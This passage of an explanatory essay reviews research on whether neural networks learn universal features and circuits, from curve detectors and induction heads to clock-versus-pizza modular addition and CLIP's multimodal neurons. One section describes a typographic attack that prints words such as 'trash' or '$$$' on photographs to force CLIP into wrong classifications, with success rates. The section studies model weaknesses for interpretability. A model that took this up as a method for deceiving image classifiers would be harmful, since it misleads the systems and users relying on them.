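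The strong version of the universality claim is that networks trained on similar data learn the same features. The weak version is that they share general principles, or draw on a common stock of possible features, but chance and design determine which features each network has. Five networks that all had a detector for curves at 30 degrees would fit the strong version. If each network had a family of curve detectors that together covered most angles, but the number of detectors and their angles differed, only the weak version would fit. In that case, researchers could use a catalogue of one network's features to decide what to look for in another, but could not predict exactly what they would find.

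### The evidence in 2020

Olah and colleagues found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in four image classifiers: AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50. They also reported a couple of low-level features in InceptionV3, in models trained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, and in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch.

These networks differ a lot in depth and design, so the detectors aren't specific to InceptionV1. But the researchers identified them by eye and were looking for features they already knew, so the comparison can show that some features recur, but not what share of a network's features do. Agreement is also least surprising in early layers like the ones they compared, since most researchers already accepted that the first layer of an image classifier learns Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes at a particular angle. Olah and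 colleagues said they didn't know whether the low-level features were typical or exceptional.

Researchers can compare two networks by running them on the same images and looking for neurons with correlated activations. However, different features can also be highly correlated, like the fur and dog-body detectors mentioned earlier. Suppose fur appears in 10% of images and dogs in 8%, and every dog has fur. A perfect fur detector and a perfect dog detector then have a correlation of 0.88, although the fur detector also fires on cats and fur coats. Highly correlated neurons therefore need further testing, for example on images with fur but no dogs.

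### Matching neurons in image classifiers

Five years before "Zoom In", Li, Yosinski and colleagues (*Convergent Learning*, 2015) trained four networks based on AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights. Each classified between 58.6% and 58.9% of the ImageNet validation images correctly. For each neuron in one network, the researchers looked for the neuron in the same layer of another network that correlated most strongly with it.

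In the first layer, the best-matched pairs of neurons had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Matches were closest on average in that layer and poorest in the fourth. Some neurons had nearly perfect counterparts in the other network, while others seemed to exist in only one.

Some neurons may be unmatched because the networks divide up the same information differently. Li and colleagues suggested that one network might use six neurons to represent faces where another uses five, leaving one neuron without a partner. They concluded that the networks learn many of the same low-dimensional subspaces but not the same basis vectors, which are the directions that individual neurons represent within a subspace.

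Matching individual neurons can understate how much two networks have in common. Suppose a network has one neuron for size and one for fur. A bear activates both, an elephant only the first, a mouse only the second and a frog neither. A second network stores the same two properties rotated by 45 degrees, so that one of its neurons gives fur plus size and the other fur minus size. Over these four animals, no neuron in the first network has a correlation stronger than 0.71 with any neuron in the second, although both networks hold the same information.

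### Universal neurons in language models

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, ran a similar test on five language models with the same design and training data but different random seeds. They chose these conditions to favour universality, so that the result would give a rough upper limit for models that differ more. The method had three steps:

1. For each neuron in one model, find the neuron in each of the other four models whose activations correlate with it best over 100 million tokens, and average the four correlations.
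2. Repeat this with each layer of the other models randomly rotated, so that every neuron is replaced by a random mixture of neurons.
3. Subtract the second average from the first to get the excess correlation.

Step 2 gives the baseline, which is how well a neuron would match if individual neurons had no special status. A neuron that averages 0.85 against real neurons and 0.25 against mixtures has an excess of 0.6. The researchers counted a neuron as universal if its excess was above 0.5, though they said there is no principled threshold.

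In the medium-sized GPT-2 design, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) counted as universal. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and 4.2% in the small GPT-2 design. The researchers speculated that universal neurons might become rarer as models grow, but they couldn't afford to train several large models to test this.

Those few neurons were unusually easy to describe. They were rarely active but sometimes fired strongly, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific thing. The researchers sorted many of them into families.

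| Family | What activates the neuron |
| --- | --- |
| Unigram | One particular word or part of a word |
| Alphabet | One letter and, less strongly, tokens that begin with it (found for 18 of the 26 letters) |
| Previous token | A property of the token before, such as containing a comma |
| Position | The token's place in the text |
| Syntax | Negation, plurals or verb forms |
| Semantic | A topic or context, such as medical text or places in Canada |

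Other neurons were easier to understand by their effect on the output. Prediction neurons raise the scores of a related set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and suppression neurons lower the scores of such a set. Entropy neurons change how confident the model is without changing which token it favours. The one Gurnee and colleagues studied most closely adds a large vector to the residual stream in a direction that barely affects any token's score. The final LayerNorm then divides the whole stream by a larger number, which shrinks all the scores. If two tokens have scores of 4 and 2, the model gives the first about 88% of their combined probability. Halving both scores reduces that to 73%. Raising the neuron's activation made the model less confident on average but more confident in some cases, so this account is probably incomplete.

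The models were much more alike in where these roles appeared than in their individual neurons. In all five medium-sized models, prediction neurons became common after about the halfway point, and suppression neurons took over in the last few layers. Five Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters showed largely the same pattern. This is good evidence for weak universality, because models that share few individual neurons still have neurons with the same roles at similar depths.

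Gurnee and colleagues took the low share as further evidence that individual neurons are the wrong unit for most purposes. That doesn't follow if Cammarata is right that most neurons have one main function, because two models could both have interpretable neurons but divide the same concepts among them differently. For example, one model might have a single neuron for vehicles where the other has separate neurons for cars and boats, and a correlation threshold would reject all three.

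### Matching latents

If neurons are an arbitrary way of dividing up a layer, sparse autoencoder latents might match better across models. Bricken and colleagues tested this in *Towards Monosemanticity* by training two one-layer transformers from different random seeds, then training a sparse autoencoder on each. Latents from the two models resembled each other more closely than they resembled their own model's neurons.

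Michael Lan and colleagues extended the comparison in 2024 to pairs of deeper models, including two sizes of Pythia. They paired latents by correlation, then tested whether the paired latents had similar geometric relations to one another in the two models. These relations were clearly more similar than under random pairing.

*Towards Universality* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2024) tested a larger difference between models by comparing Pythia-160M, a transformer, with a Mamba model of similar size trained on the same text. Mamba has no attention heads. It processes text in order and carries information forward in a running state that it updates at every token. The researchers trained a dictionary of 24,576 latents for every layer of both models, then used a million tokens of web text to look for the best match in Mamba for each Pythia latent.

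| What they compared with Pythia's latents | Average correlation of the best match |
| --- | --- |
| Latents from Mamba | 0.74 |
| Latents from a second Pythia model with a different seed | 0.76 |
| Latents from a second set of dictionaries for the same Pythia model | 0.81 |

The last two rows are ceilings that show how much agreement to expect when less has changed. Changing the architecture lowered the correlation by only 0.02 more than changing the seed did. The Mamba comparison fell 0.26 short of a perfect match, but two sets of dictionaries for one model already fell 0.19 short. Correlations between the two models' neurons, which served as the floor, were close to zero. Matches also tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a latent in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 layers usually had its partner around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

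These numbers look much better than the overlap of about 30% that Paulo and Belrose found between two dictionaries for one layer, partly because a latent can have a highly correlated partner without a one-to-one counterpart. Wang and colleagues matched each latent to one of about 590,000 Mamba latents, and several could share the same match.

A bigger concern is that the closest matches were mostly between simple latents. More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a match with a correlation above 0.95, but pairs with correlations near 1 typically responded to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a suffix. More complex latents mostly had correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, often because the two latents in a pair responded to the same theme but most strongly to different examples of it. Latents with correlations below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable.

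Latents for single tokens also appear in transformers with random weights, so two untrained networks might produce many well-matched latents, and comparing neurons wouldn't reveal this. A better baseline would be the score for two networks with random weights. Without it, the high average is convincing evidence that both models represent tokens in similar ways, but weaker evidence that training led them to the same abstract features.

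### One dictionary for several models

Researchers can train one dictionary on several models at once instead of training separate dictionaries and matching them afterwards. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a method for this, the crosscoder, in 2024. Each latent has one activation but a separate direction for each model. In a comparison of two models, if a latent's direction for one model has a length close to zero, the latent seems to exist only in the other.

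The sparsity penalty can make this misleading. Suppose a feature contributes 3 to the activations of model A and 0.4 to those of model B, and the penalty is the latent's activation times the sum of the lengths of its two directions. With a penalty weight of 1, the best reconstruction for each model is its true contribution minus 0.5, or zero if that is negative. The crosscoder therefore gives 2.5 for A and nothing for B, and the feature looks exclusive to A. In 2025, Julian Minder and colleagues found this problem when they compared the base and chat versions of a Gemma 2 model. Many latents that seemed new in the chat model were already present in the base model.

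A joint dictionary can also overstate how much two models share. Training favors using one latent for both models, so the dictionary may merge different features that usually occur together, such as fur in one network and dogs in another. The method has no natural baseline either, because sharing is built into it. Comparing a base model with its chat version provides little evidence about universality, because the chat model starts from the base model's weights.

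### Do whole representations converge?

Minyoung Huh and three colleagues made a broader claim in 2024, the Platonic representation hypothesis. They proposed that as models become more capable, their representations become more alike, even between image models and text models, because all of them are approaching the same statistical model of the world.

To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give photographs to the first and their captions to the second, then check whether the same items are close together in both models. Some measures compare the similarities between all pairs of items, while others compare only each item's nearest neighbours.

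*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that many of these scores rise with model size even when the representations have nothing in common. One cause is width, the number of dimensions d. For random, unrelated vectors, linear CKA, a popular measure, gives roughly d/(n + d), where n is the number of items. With 1,024 items, unrelated representations would score about 0.2 at 256 dimensions and 0.5 at 1,024. Real activations vary less evenly across dimensions, so width probably affects their scores less. The neighbour overlap expected by chance is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours. With ten neighbours and 1,024 items, that is about 1% at any width.

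The other cause is depth. Researchers usually report the best score over all pairs of layers, and deeper models offer more pairs, so the best score is higher by chance alone.

To see which scores arise by chance, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their photographs, then repeated the whole calculation, including the search for the best pair of layers. They did this many times, set the 95th percentile of the resulting scores as the new zero, and rescaled the rest. With a chance threshold of 0.5, a score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.2. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models and measured how closely the similarity scores followed the language models' capability.

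| Measure | Correlation with capability, raw | After correction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear CKA (similarities between all pairs) | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance (overall shape, after rotation) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Overlap of the ten nearest neighbours | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

More capable models agree more about which items are neighbours, but there is little evidence that their overall geometry converges. The models didn't agree on distances, even between close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues regard this as a weaker form of the Platonic hypothesis, not a refutation. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) also reports that the link between performance and similarity holds only for neighbour overlap, and that researchers don't agree on what the representations are converging to. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that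 the contrast is not simply local versus global, because the measures also differ in what they compare.

*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection called the disjunction problem. If a state occurs in response to both cats and cars, it could represent cats, cars or "cat or car". Measures based on how activations vary together can't determine which, so they can't show that two models represent the same thing. The dispute over neuron 4e:55 is a practical example of this problem.

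### Why similar geometry isn't enough

*A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026) states the Platonic hypothesis as convergence to one representation "up to some transform". How much this implies about features depends on which transforms are allowed. Most similarity measures ignore rotation, so the two networks in the bear and frog example would get a perfect score even though their neurons don't match.

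Identical geometry would still be a substantial finding. If two networks differ only by a rotation, linear probes can read the same properties from both. But the distances don't show which directions the later layers use. One network might use size and fur separately, while the other uses only their sum.

Agreement about neighbours implies even less, because two networks can agree on neighbours when only one of them represents a property as a direction. Suppose one network places twelve temperatures in order along a straight line and another places them in order around three-quarters of a circle. Each temperature has the same nearest neighbours in both networks. One direction gives the temperature in the first network, but no single direction puts all twelve in order in the second.

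### A prediction about brains

Olah and colleagues suggested in 2020 that artificial networks might reveal features that biologists had not yet found in brains. They wrote that a successful prediction of this kind would be "extremely strong evidence" for universality. Some neuroscientists had told them that high-low frequency detectors were a candidate.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, reported something similar in mice. They showed awake mice 5,100 photographs while recording thousands of neurons in the primary visual cortex, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see. They then trained a small convolutional network to predict each neuron's response, and used it to generate 20 images per neuron that differed from one another as much as possible but were all predicted to excite the neuron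 strongly. The next day, they showed these images to the same mice. The images produced about 75% of the response to each neuron's best image, compared with the model's prediction of at least 85%.

For many neurons, the images had two parts. The pattern had to stay the same in one part of the neuron's field of view, while the other part could contain any patch of a certain texture. About 77% of neurons preferred finer detail in the textured part than in the fixed part, and 5% preferred the reverse. The researchers also took outlines of birds from photographs and filled the bird and the background with different stripes. The model predicted that 99% of the neurons would respond most to a picture containing a boundary. For 39%, the two sides differed only in how fine the stripes were.

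Ding and colleagues say that this closely parallels high-low frequency detectors and may be a shared way of finding the edges of objects. The parallel is more convincing because they generated images from recorded responses instead of testing the mice with fine and coarse patterns chosen in advance.

Still, the two features differ. The mouse neurons combine a fixed pattern with a movable texture, and they only tend to show the difference in detail that defines the artificial detectors. Ding and colleagues also ran the boundary tests only on the convolutional network that stood in for the mouse, and such a network might itself favour these features. They reduced this risk by checking many of the generated images in live mice and repeating the image generation with a different network design, but they didn't show the striped birds to the mice.

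The finding therefore supports the 2020 prediction, but the features it matches are analogous, which fits weak universality better than strong. A more direct test would be to show live mice the images that the circuits researchers had used on InceptionV1, which have fine patterns on one side and coarse ones on the other, rotated to every angle.

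## Do different models learn the same circuits?

Two networks can have matching features and still compute them differently. Suppose both have detectors for wheels, windows and cars. In one, the car detector has positive weights from wheels and windows. In the other, it gets its input from detectors of shiny metal and road. Comparing activations would match all three features, but an explanation of the first car circuit would be wrong for the second. This is why Olah and colleagues wanted to see the same pattern of weights between the same features in many models before calling a circuit universal.

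That test is rarely possible for language-model circuits, which usually consist of attention heads rather than features. Researchers who say that two models have the same circuit may mean that the weights match, that different weights carry out the same steps, or only that both models use the same general kind of solution.

### Induction heads in 34 models

The best evidence for shared circuits comes from induction heads, which continue a sequence that has already appeared in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues looked for them in 34 transformers, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters (*In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, 2022). They couldn't read the weights of the large models, so they defined induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head counted if it attended to the token that followed the current token's previous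 occurrence and made that token more likely to be predicted next.

They also measured in-context learning, which is how much a model's predictions improve as it reads more of a text. They scored it by subtracting the loss on the 500th token from the loss on the 50th. Early in training, the score was below 0.15. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it rose to around 0.4 and stayed there. At 0.4, the model gives the correct token roughly 1.5 times as much probability at the later position. Induction heads appeared in the same period. One-layer models, in which no head can use another's output, developed no induction heads and never showed this rise.

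Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads do most of the in-context learning in transformers of any size. They made six arguments for this and rated the strength of each.

| Argument | Small models with attention only | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The heads and in-context learning appear together | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Changing when the heads can form also moves the jump | Medium | Medium | Weak |
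| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Strong | Medium | Not tested |
| Some of these heads also translate or match abstract patterns | – | – | Plausible only |
| The mechanism implies that the heads should help | Weak | – | – |
| Large models look like small ones on every measure | – | – | By analogy only |

The second argument rests on an experiment that changed the architecture so that a single head had access to the token before each position, information an induction head normally gets from an earlier head. With this change, one-layer models showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it sooner. If something unrelated to induction caused the jump, it is hard to explain why this change would have affected it.

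For large models, the evidence linking induction heads to in-context learning is mostly a rough correlation. "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" used only about 15 snapshots of each model, with the amount of training doubling between most of them, so the heads and the jump in in-context learning could have appeared some way apart. Other circuits made of several heads may also have formed in the same period, and larger models have more heads to build them from. The examples from the 13-billion-parameter model are suggestive, though. One head that copied random sequences also helped with translation. While the model produced a German sentence, this head attended to the words that should come next in the English and French versions.

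Nearly every transformer with two or more layers seems to develop induction heads. But these heads are defined by their behaviour, so finding them in two models doesn't show that the weights are alike, and in one case they seem not to be. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence that GPT-2 has a second kind of induction circuit. In the usual kind, an early head marks "Dursley" with the information that "Mr" came before it, and when "Mr" appears again, a later head looks for that mark. In the second kind, an early head finds the first "Mr" and copies its position, say 1, to the new one. The later head adds one and attends to position 2, where "Dursley" is. Both circuits give the same answer, but intervening on the mark would disrupt only the first.

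The second circuit works only if the model adds position information to the residual stream, which the 34 models didn't do. So the architecture partly determines which circuit a model can learn.

### Induction without attention

A model with no attention heads is a harder test. In *Towards Universality*, Wang and colleagues compared circuits as well as latents, and looked for induction in a Mamba model with 130 million parameters. Each Mamba layer has a running state and a short convolution that mixes a token with the few before it.

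The researchers ran the model on sequences of the form A B … A, where it should predict B, and replaced parts of its activations with those from a sequence containing a different B. Replacing the state at layer 17 reduced the score for B the most. Replacing it at layer 20 had a weaker effect, and most other layers hardly mattered. They then traced what goes into the layer 17 state. In the Dursley example, the convolution combines "Mr" and "Dursley" and writes the pair into the state, and the second "Mr" retrieves it.

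Transformers and Mamba therefore both store each token with the one before it and look up the pair later. One odd difference is that Mamba writes the pair one token late, at the word after "Dursley", although it could do so immediately. The researchers saw the same delay in an early look at how Mamba handles the indirect object task, and don't know why it happens. They also acknowledge that they haven't measured how similar the circuits are. Still, this is good evidence that the algorithm doesn't depend on attention, at least for a task as simple and useful as repeating a sequence.

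### The clock and the pizza

Induction may be a favourable case for universality, because there are few simple ways to do it. There are more ways to add numbers modulo 59, the task that Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave to small transformers in *The Clock and the Pizza*. Some of the transformers used ordinary attention, and others used constant attention, which gives both numbers the same weight whatever they are. Both designs learned the task and placed the numbers around circles, as did the modular addition network that Nanda and his colleagues had studied. Zhong, Liu and colleagues concluded that the two designs then used the circles differently.

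On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees, so 1 is at 30 degrees and 3 is at 90. The clock algorithm, which Nanda's team described, adds these angles to get 120 degrees, which is 4. It does this by multiplying sines and cosines, which attention can do because each head multiplies what it copies by an attention weight that depends on the tokens.

The pizza algorithm instead averages the two points, which usually gives a point inside the circle. For 1 and 3, the average lies at 60 degrees. For 8 and 8, which also add up to 4 on a clock, it lies directly opposite, at 240 degrees. The averages of all pairs that add up to 4 lie on this line through the centre, and every other sum has its own line. The network only has to work out which line the point is near, like choosing a slice of pizza and the slice opposite.

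The network can do this with absolute values, which ReLU neurons compute easily. For any angle t, |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, so this step doubles the 60 degrees back to 120. It also gives the same result for 60 and 240 degrees.

The two algorithms give different scores to a candidate answer c, where w sets the spacing of the numbers around the circle:

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

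The extra factor is the distance of the average from the centre. It is 0.87 for 1 and 3, but 0 for 5 and 11, which are on opposite sides of the clock. It is also 0 for 1 and 7 and for 2 and 8, so the network can't tell these sums apart. Networks reduce the problem by using several circles with different spacings, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. The constant-attention network got 32.8% of sums right with only one of its circles and 91.4% with three.

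Zhong and colleagues used this weakness to tell the algorithms apart. The score for the right answer depended heavily on the distance between the two numbers in the constant-attention network, but much less in the ordinary transformer. When they isolated a single circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula.

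They then trained many networks with attention between constant and ordinary. Networks closer to ordinary attention mostly learned the clock, and those closer to constant attention mostly learned the pizza, with a sharp change between the two. In wider networks, the change came closer to ordinary attention. All of these networks solved the task perfectly, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the difference.

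A less famous result may be worse for universality. Only about a third of the one-layer transformers, and 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers, met the researchers' strict criterion for arranging numbers in circles. Others arranged the numbers along lines or in more complicated curves. Zhong and colleagues left those solutions for future work, so there are probably other algorithms besides the two that researchers have explained, the clock and the pizza.

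### Are they really different?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets us identify a number from its remainders. For example, many numbers below 91 leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, and many leave a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, but only 10 does both.

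On their account, trained networks do this approximately. Each neuron is active for a set of possible answers, and neurons with different frequencies are active for different sets. The right answer is the one that belongs to all the active neurons' sets. The theory predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The researchers confirmed this prediction for clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention.

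The similarity is real, but the description covers both algorithms because it leaves out how they differ. McCracken and colleagues compare it to a search algorithm that programmers can write with different data structures. Predicting which sums a network will get wrong requires knowing which version it has.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) goes further, arguing that the clock doesn't occur in practice. It starts from the finding that the input to each first-layer neuron, before the ReLU, is close to a wave in the first number plus a wave in the second. If both waves peak at the same number, the neurons together encode the sum of the two points on the circle, which is the pizza's representation. If the peaks are unrelated, the neurons encode the two numbers separately on a doughnut-shaped surface, which isn't the clock's representation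 either.

The researchers then measured where the neurons peaked in hundreds of trained networks. With both ordinary and constant attention, the two peaks mostly coincided. The neurons in the original clock network, published by Zhong and colleagues, also formed a pizza-like disc. Only networks that received the two numbers side by side, rather than added together, formed the doughnut. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a flattened version of the doughnut and conclude that the clock and the pizza are no longer a counterexample to universality.

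I think the two unifying papers are probably right about the first layer, and re-analysing the disputed network makes their case much stronger. If they are right, the earlier account of modular addition, in which the neurons multiply sines and cosines, would have to change. But the two kinds of network still gave different results on Zhong and colleagues' tests, so they must differ somewhere else, for example in how they combine their frequencies. The two papers share most of their authors, and both deal only with modular addition.

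### Combining rotations and reorderings

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) studied a larger family of tasks. A group is a set whose members can be combined in pairs to give another member of the set, under a few rules. Hours on a clock form a group under addition. The 120 ways of reordering five objects also form a group, where combining two reorderings means doing one after the other. For each of seven groups, they trained networks to predict the result of combining two members.

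They proposed one algorithm for all of these tasks:

1. Turn each of the two inputs into a matrix.
2. Multiply the matrices, which gives the matrix of the combined result.
3. Compare this with the matrix of every possible answer and give the highest score to the best match.

Mathematicians call such a translation into matrices a representation. The simplest useful one assigns +1 to reorderings that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. Two odd reorderings combine to an even one, just as −1 × −1 = 1. This sign representation only narrows the 120 candidates to 60, but others, with 4 × 4 matrices or larger, can identify the answer. For clock arithmetic, the matrices are rotations, and the algorithm is the one Nanda and his colleagues had found.

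Each group has a fixed list of basic representations, and a network can use any combination that works. The combination varied across 50 networks that differed only in their random seed. The sign representation and one with 4 × 4 matrices were the most common, others appeared less often, and the one with 6 × 6 matrices never did. Most networks used two representations, but some used more. The order in which they learned them also varied, and networks sometimes used larger matrices rather than smaller ones.

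Chughtai and colleagues read this as good evidence for weak universality and against the strong version. They also thought a periodic table of features, like the one Olah and colleagues had imagined, was still possible. In this case, the table is the list of representations, which mathematicians had worked out long before.

But the algorithm is in dispute. According to McCracken and colleagues, Stander and others later studied networks trained on reorderings under identical conditions and found a different algorithm. Those networks seemed to sort the possible answers into sets called cosets and identify which ones contained the right answer. In arithmetic modulo 6, for example, 1 and 4 form a coset because both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3. McCracken and colleagues count this finding as support for their own theory, which uses approximate cosets.

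Two teams found different algorithms in the same kind of network. Méloux and colleagues had shown that many explanations can fit one small network, which makes universality hard to test here, because a difference between two published circuits might reflect the networks or only how researchers described them.

### The same steps, carried out by different heads

Circuits in language models can also recur across tasks. In 2023, Jack Merullo and two colleagues found that the indirect object circuit from GPT-2 small also exists in a larger GPT-2 model. They then gave that model a task in which the prompt lists several coloured objects and asks for the colour of one. About 78% of the heads in the two circuits were the same. But some heads that steer the model away from the wrong name did little to steer it away from the wrong colours. When the researchers adjusted four of these heads to work as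 they do in the name task, accuracy on the colour task rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. The heads thus seem to do a general job, such as choosing one item from a list.

In 2024, Curt Tigges and three colleagues followed circuits through training in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Models of different sizes developed the same abilities, and the types of head behind them, after similar amounts of training. Within one model, the particular heads could change while the overall algorithm stayed the same. For example, one head might stop copying names and another might start. Larger models also tended to have larger circuits.

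A list of heads can therefore go out of date during the training of a single model. Researchers can say that the algorithm stayed the same only if they have already grouped the heads by role, and two heads with the same role may use quite different features.

There is less evidence from larger models. In 2025, Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark studied addition in three language models with 6 to 8 billion parameters. They found that all three represent numbers on a helix, which combines circles of several periods with a straight line for size, and proposed that the models add with a version of the clock algorithm. But they couldn't determine exactly which trigonometric operations the MLP layers perform, which is where the clock and pizza algorithms differ. The periodic features that Feucht and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B and the last-digit path in Claude 3.5 Haiku are broadly consistent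 with these results. The similarities could come from the way we write numbers in base 10, and none of these studies shows that the weights match.

### What the models share

The evidence is weakest for shared components. Even in one model, an attention head can lose its role during training. The evidence for shared algorithms is stronger, but only for a few tasks and at a fairly coarse level of description. For example, "find what came next last time" describes two different circuits in transformers and another in Mamba. For the tasks researchers understand best, different models learn solutions from the same family.

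Modular addition shows why chance can decide which member of a family a network learns. With a prime modulus such as 113, there are 56 possible frequencies, and relabelling the numbers can turn any one of them into any other, so the task favours no frequency. There are about 3.8 million possible sets of five frequencies, so two networks that each use five will almost never learn the same set. But someone who knows the family can quickly find a new network's frequencies in its embedding matrix, without working out the algorithm again.

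Language models probably learn similar circuits for some tasks but not for others. Repeating a sequence is so useful and simple that most models arrive at similar solutions. Where many solutions work equally well, the choice is more likely to depend on the random seed. Researchers could test this by training several language models that differ only in their seeds and comparing the weights of their circuits, as Elhage and colleagues did for the induction heads inside one model. If only the circuits for common tasks matched, researchers would know which results they can carry over to the next model.

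## Do networks have single units for abstract concepts?

Most of the readable units described so far respond to a particular visual or written form, such as a curve, a dog's head or Arabic script. A unit for an idea is harder to establish, because it would have to respond to the idea in forms whose pixels have almost nothing in common, such as a photograph of an actor, a sketch of her and her printed name.

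Human brains seem to contain single cells for abstract concepts. In 2005, the neuroscientist Quiroga and four colleagues described neurons that respond to particular people. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation* describes one in the hippocampus that responded to pictures of Halle Berry as Catwoman, to drawings of her and to the text "Halle Berry", but not to other famous actors.

### Spider-Man in CLIP

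Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, reported something similar in CLIP, which OpenAI had trained to match images from the internet with their captions. CLIP processes images and text in separate halves. The researchers studied neurons near the end of the image half, which could respond to a word only if it appeared in the picture.

Neuron 244 in CLIP responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, to comics and drawings of him, and to a picture of the word "spider". A neuron in InceptionV1 that detects people responds to photographs of faces, but not much to drawings of faces or to text. CLIP also has neurons for emotions, seasons, art styles and regions of the world. Its neuron for yellow responds to the colour and to pictures of the words "banana" and "lemon".

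The researchers checked a sample of 50 neurons from this layer. They judged 76% interpretable and another 18% polysemantic but partly interpretable. With so few neurons, the 76% figure could be anywhere from 64% to 88% for the whole layer.

Even in CLIP, though, most ideas don't have a neuron of their own. CLIP represents the vast majority of people it recognises with combinations of neurons. OpenAI reported that CLIP can often tell that a photograph shows San Francisco, and sometimes which neighbourhood, but found no San Francisco neuron. The city didn't seem to break down into neat parts such as "California" and "city" either. Emotions were easier to break down. English has many more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons, and CLIP seems to represent the others by combining neurons. For example, "bored" corresponds roughly to a relaxed neuron plus a grumpy one.

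### Fooling CLIP with written words

If CLIP uses the same neurons for an object and for words about it, writing the right word on a photograph should change how CLIP classifies it. Goh and colleagues tested this by printing a short text in the same eight places on each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They then counted how often a classifier built on CLIP switched to the intended class.

| Intended wrong answer | Text on the photograph | Pixels changed | Success rate |
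| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Waste container | trash | 7.6% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.3% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.4% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | $$$ | 7.0% | 36.4% |

Handwritten labels on real objects often worked too. The researchers found "shark" by searching the names of ImageNet classes, but they found the other three by looking for neurons that responded to particular text. The piggy bank neuron, for instance, also responds to "price" and "cheap". Someone who thought it just detected pig-shaped objects would have had no reason to expect that dollar signs could make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank.

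This is good evidence that the written word and the object affect CLIP's answer in similar ways. It is weaker evidence about any one neuron, because printing "trash" on a photograph changes the activations of many neurons at once. Goh and colleagues tested individual neurons more directly, using emotions. For each of their published emotion combinations, they raised the activation of the most important image neuron while CLIP processed a blank image, and confirmed that the score for the emotion word went up.

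### Concept or topic?

The neurons are also less selective than their names suggest. The researchers labelled about 650 images that activated a Donald Trump neuron to different degrees. More than 90% of the images that activated it by over 30 standard deviations were related to Trump, but the neuron also responded, more weakly, to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence. The researchers compared such neurons to a landscape of associations in which the person is the tallest peak.

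An East Africa neuron is a more serious case. It responded most strongly to flags, country names and other national symbols, but its moderate activations, which are far more common, seemed to be mostly responses to people's ethnicity. The label "East Africa" describes the neuron's strongest activations but not its usual ones.

Neuroscientists sometimes call the human cells "concept neurons". Goh and colleagues avoided this term for artificial neurons because it might encourage people to read too much into them. They preferred to think of them as visual versions of topics, the groupings of related words in a language model. This fits the evidence better, because a topic can include both spiders and Spider-Man, while a unit for the concept of Spider-Man shouldn't respond to an ordinary spider.

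Some neurons responded to things that had only a name in common. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and Philip. Goh and colleagues suggested that such a neuron might start from a superficial overlap and then generalise in several directions. This closely resembles the recursive generalization that Cammarata, a co-author, proposed in 2026.

### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

CLIP learned from pairs of images and captions, so its training directly encouraged it to treat a picture and its name alike. The best-known example from a language model is a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, which Templeton and colleagues found in their largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. Its strongest activations were essentially all on references to the bridge. The researchers also tested the first sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian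 and Greek, with any English in brackets removed. This latent had the highest average activation in the dictionary on every one.

The bridge latent also responded to photographs of the bridge. The researchers had trained the dictionary only on text, so that training couldn't have taught the latent to group pictures of the bridge with text about it. The model itself must represent the two in partly the same direction. Some latents respond strongly to almost any image, so the researchers excluded those that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift. Of the remaining latents, the bridge latent was the most active on a picture of the bridge.

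Other latents grouped things by purpose rather than appearance. One for hidden backdoors in software was also active on pictures of concealed cameras and of jewellery containing a USB drive. Another responded to errors in Python, C and Scheme code, such as a misspelt variable name or a division by zero, but not to spelling mistakes in English prose. It was the only code latent the researchers had found that clearly worked across very different programming languages. Most other code latents carried over from Python to related languages such as Java, but not to Haskell.

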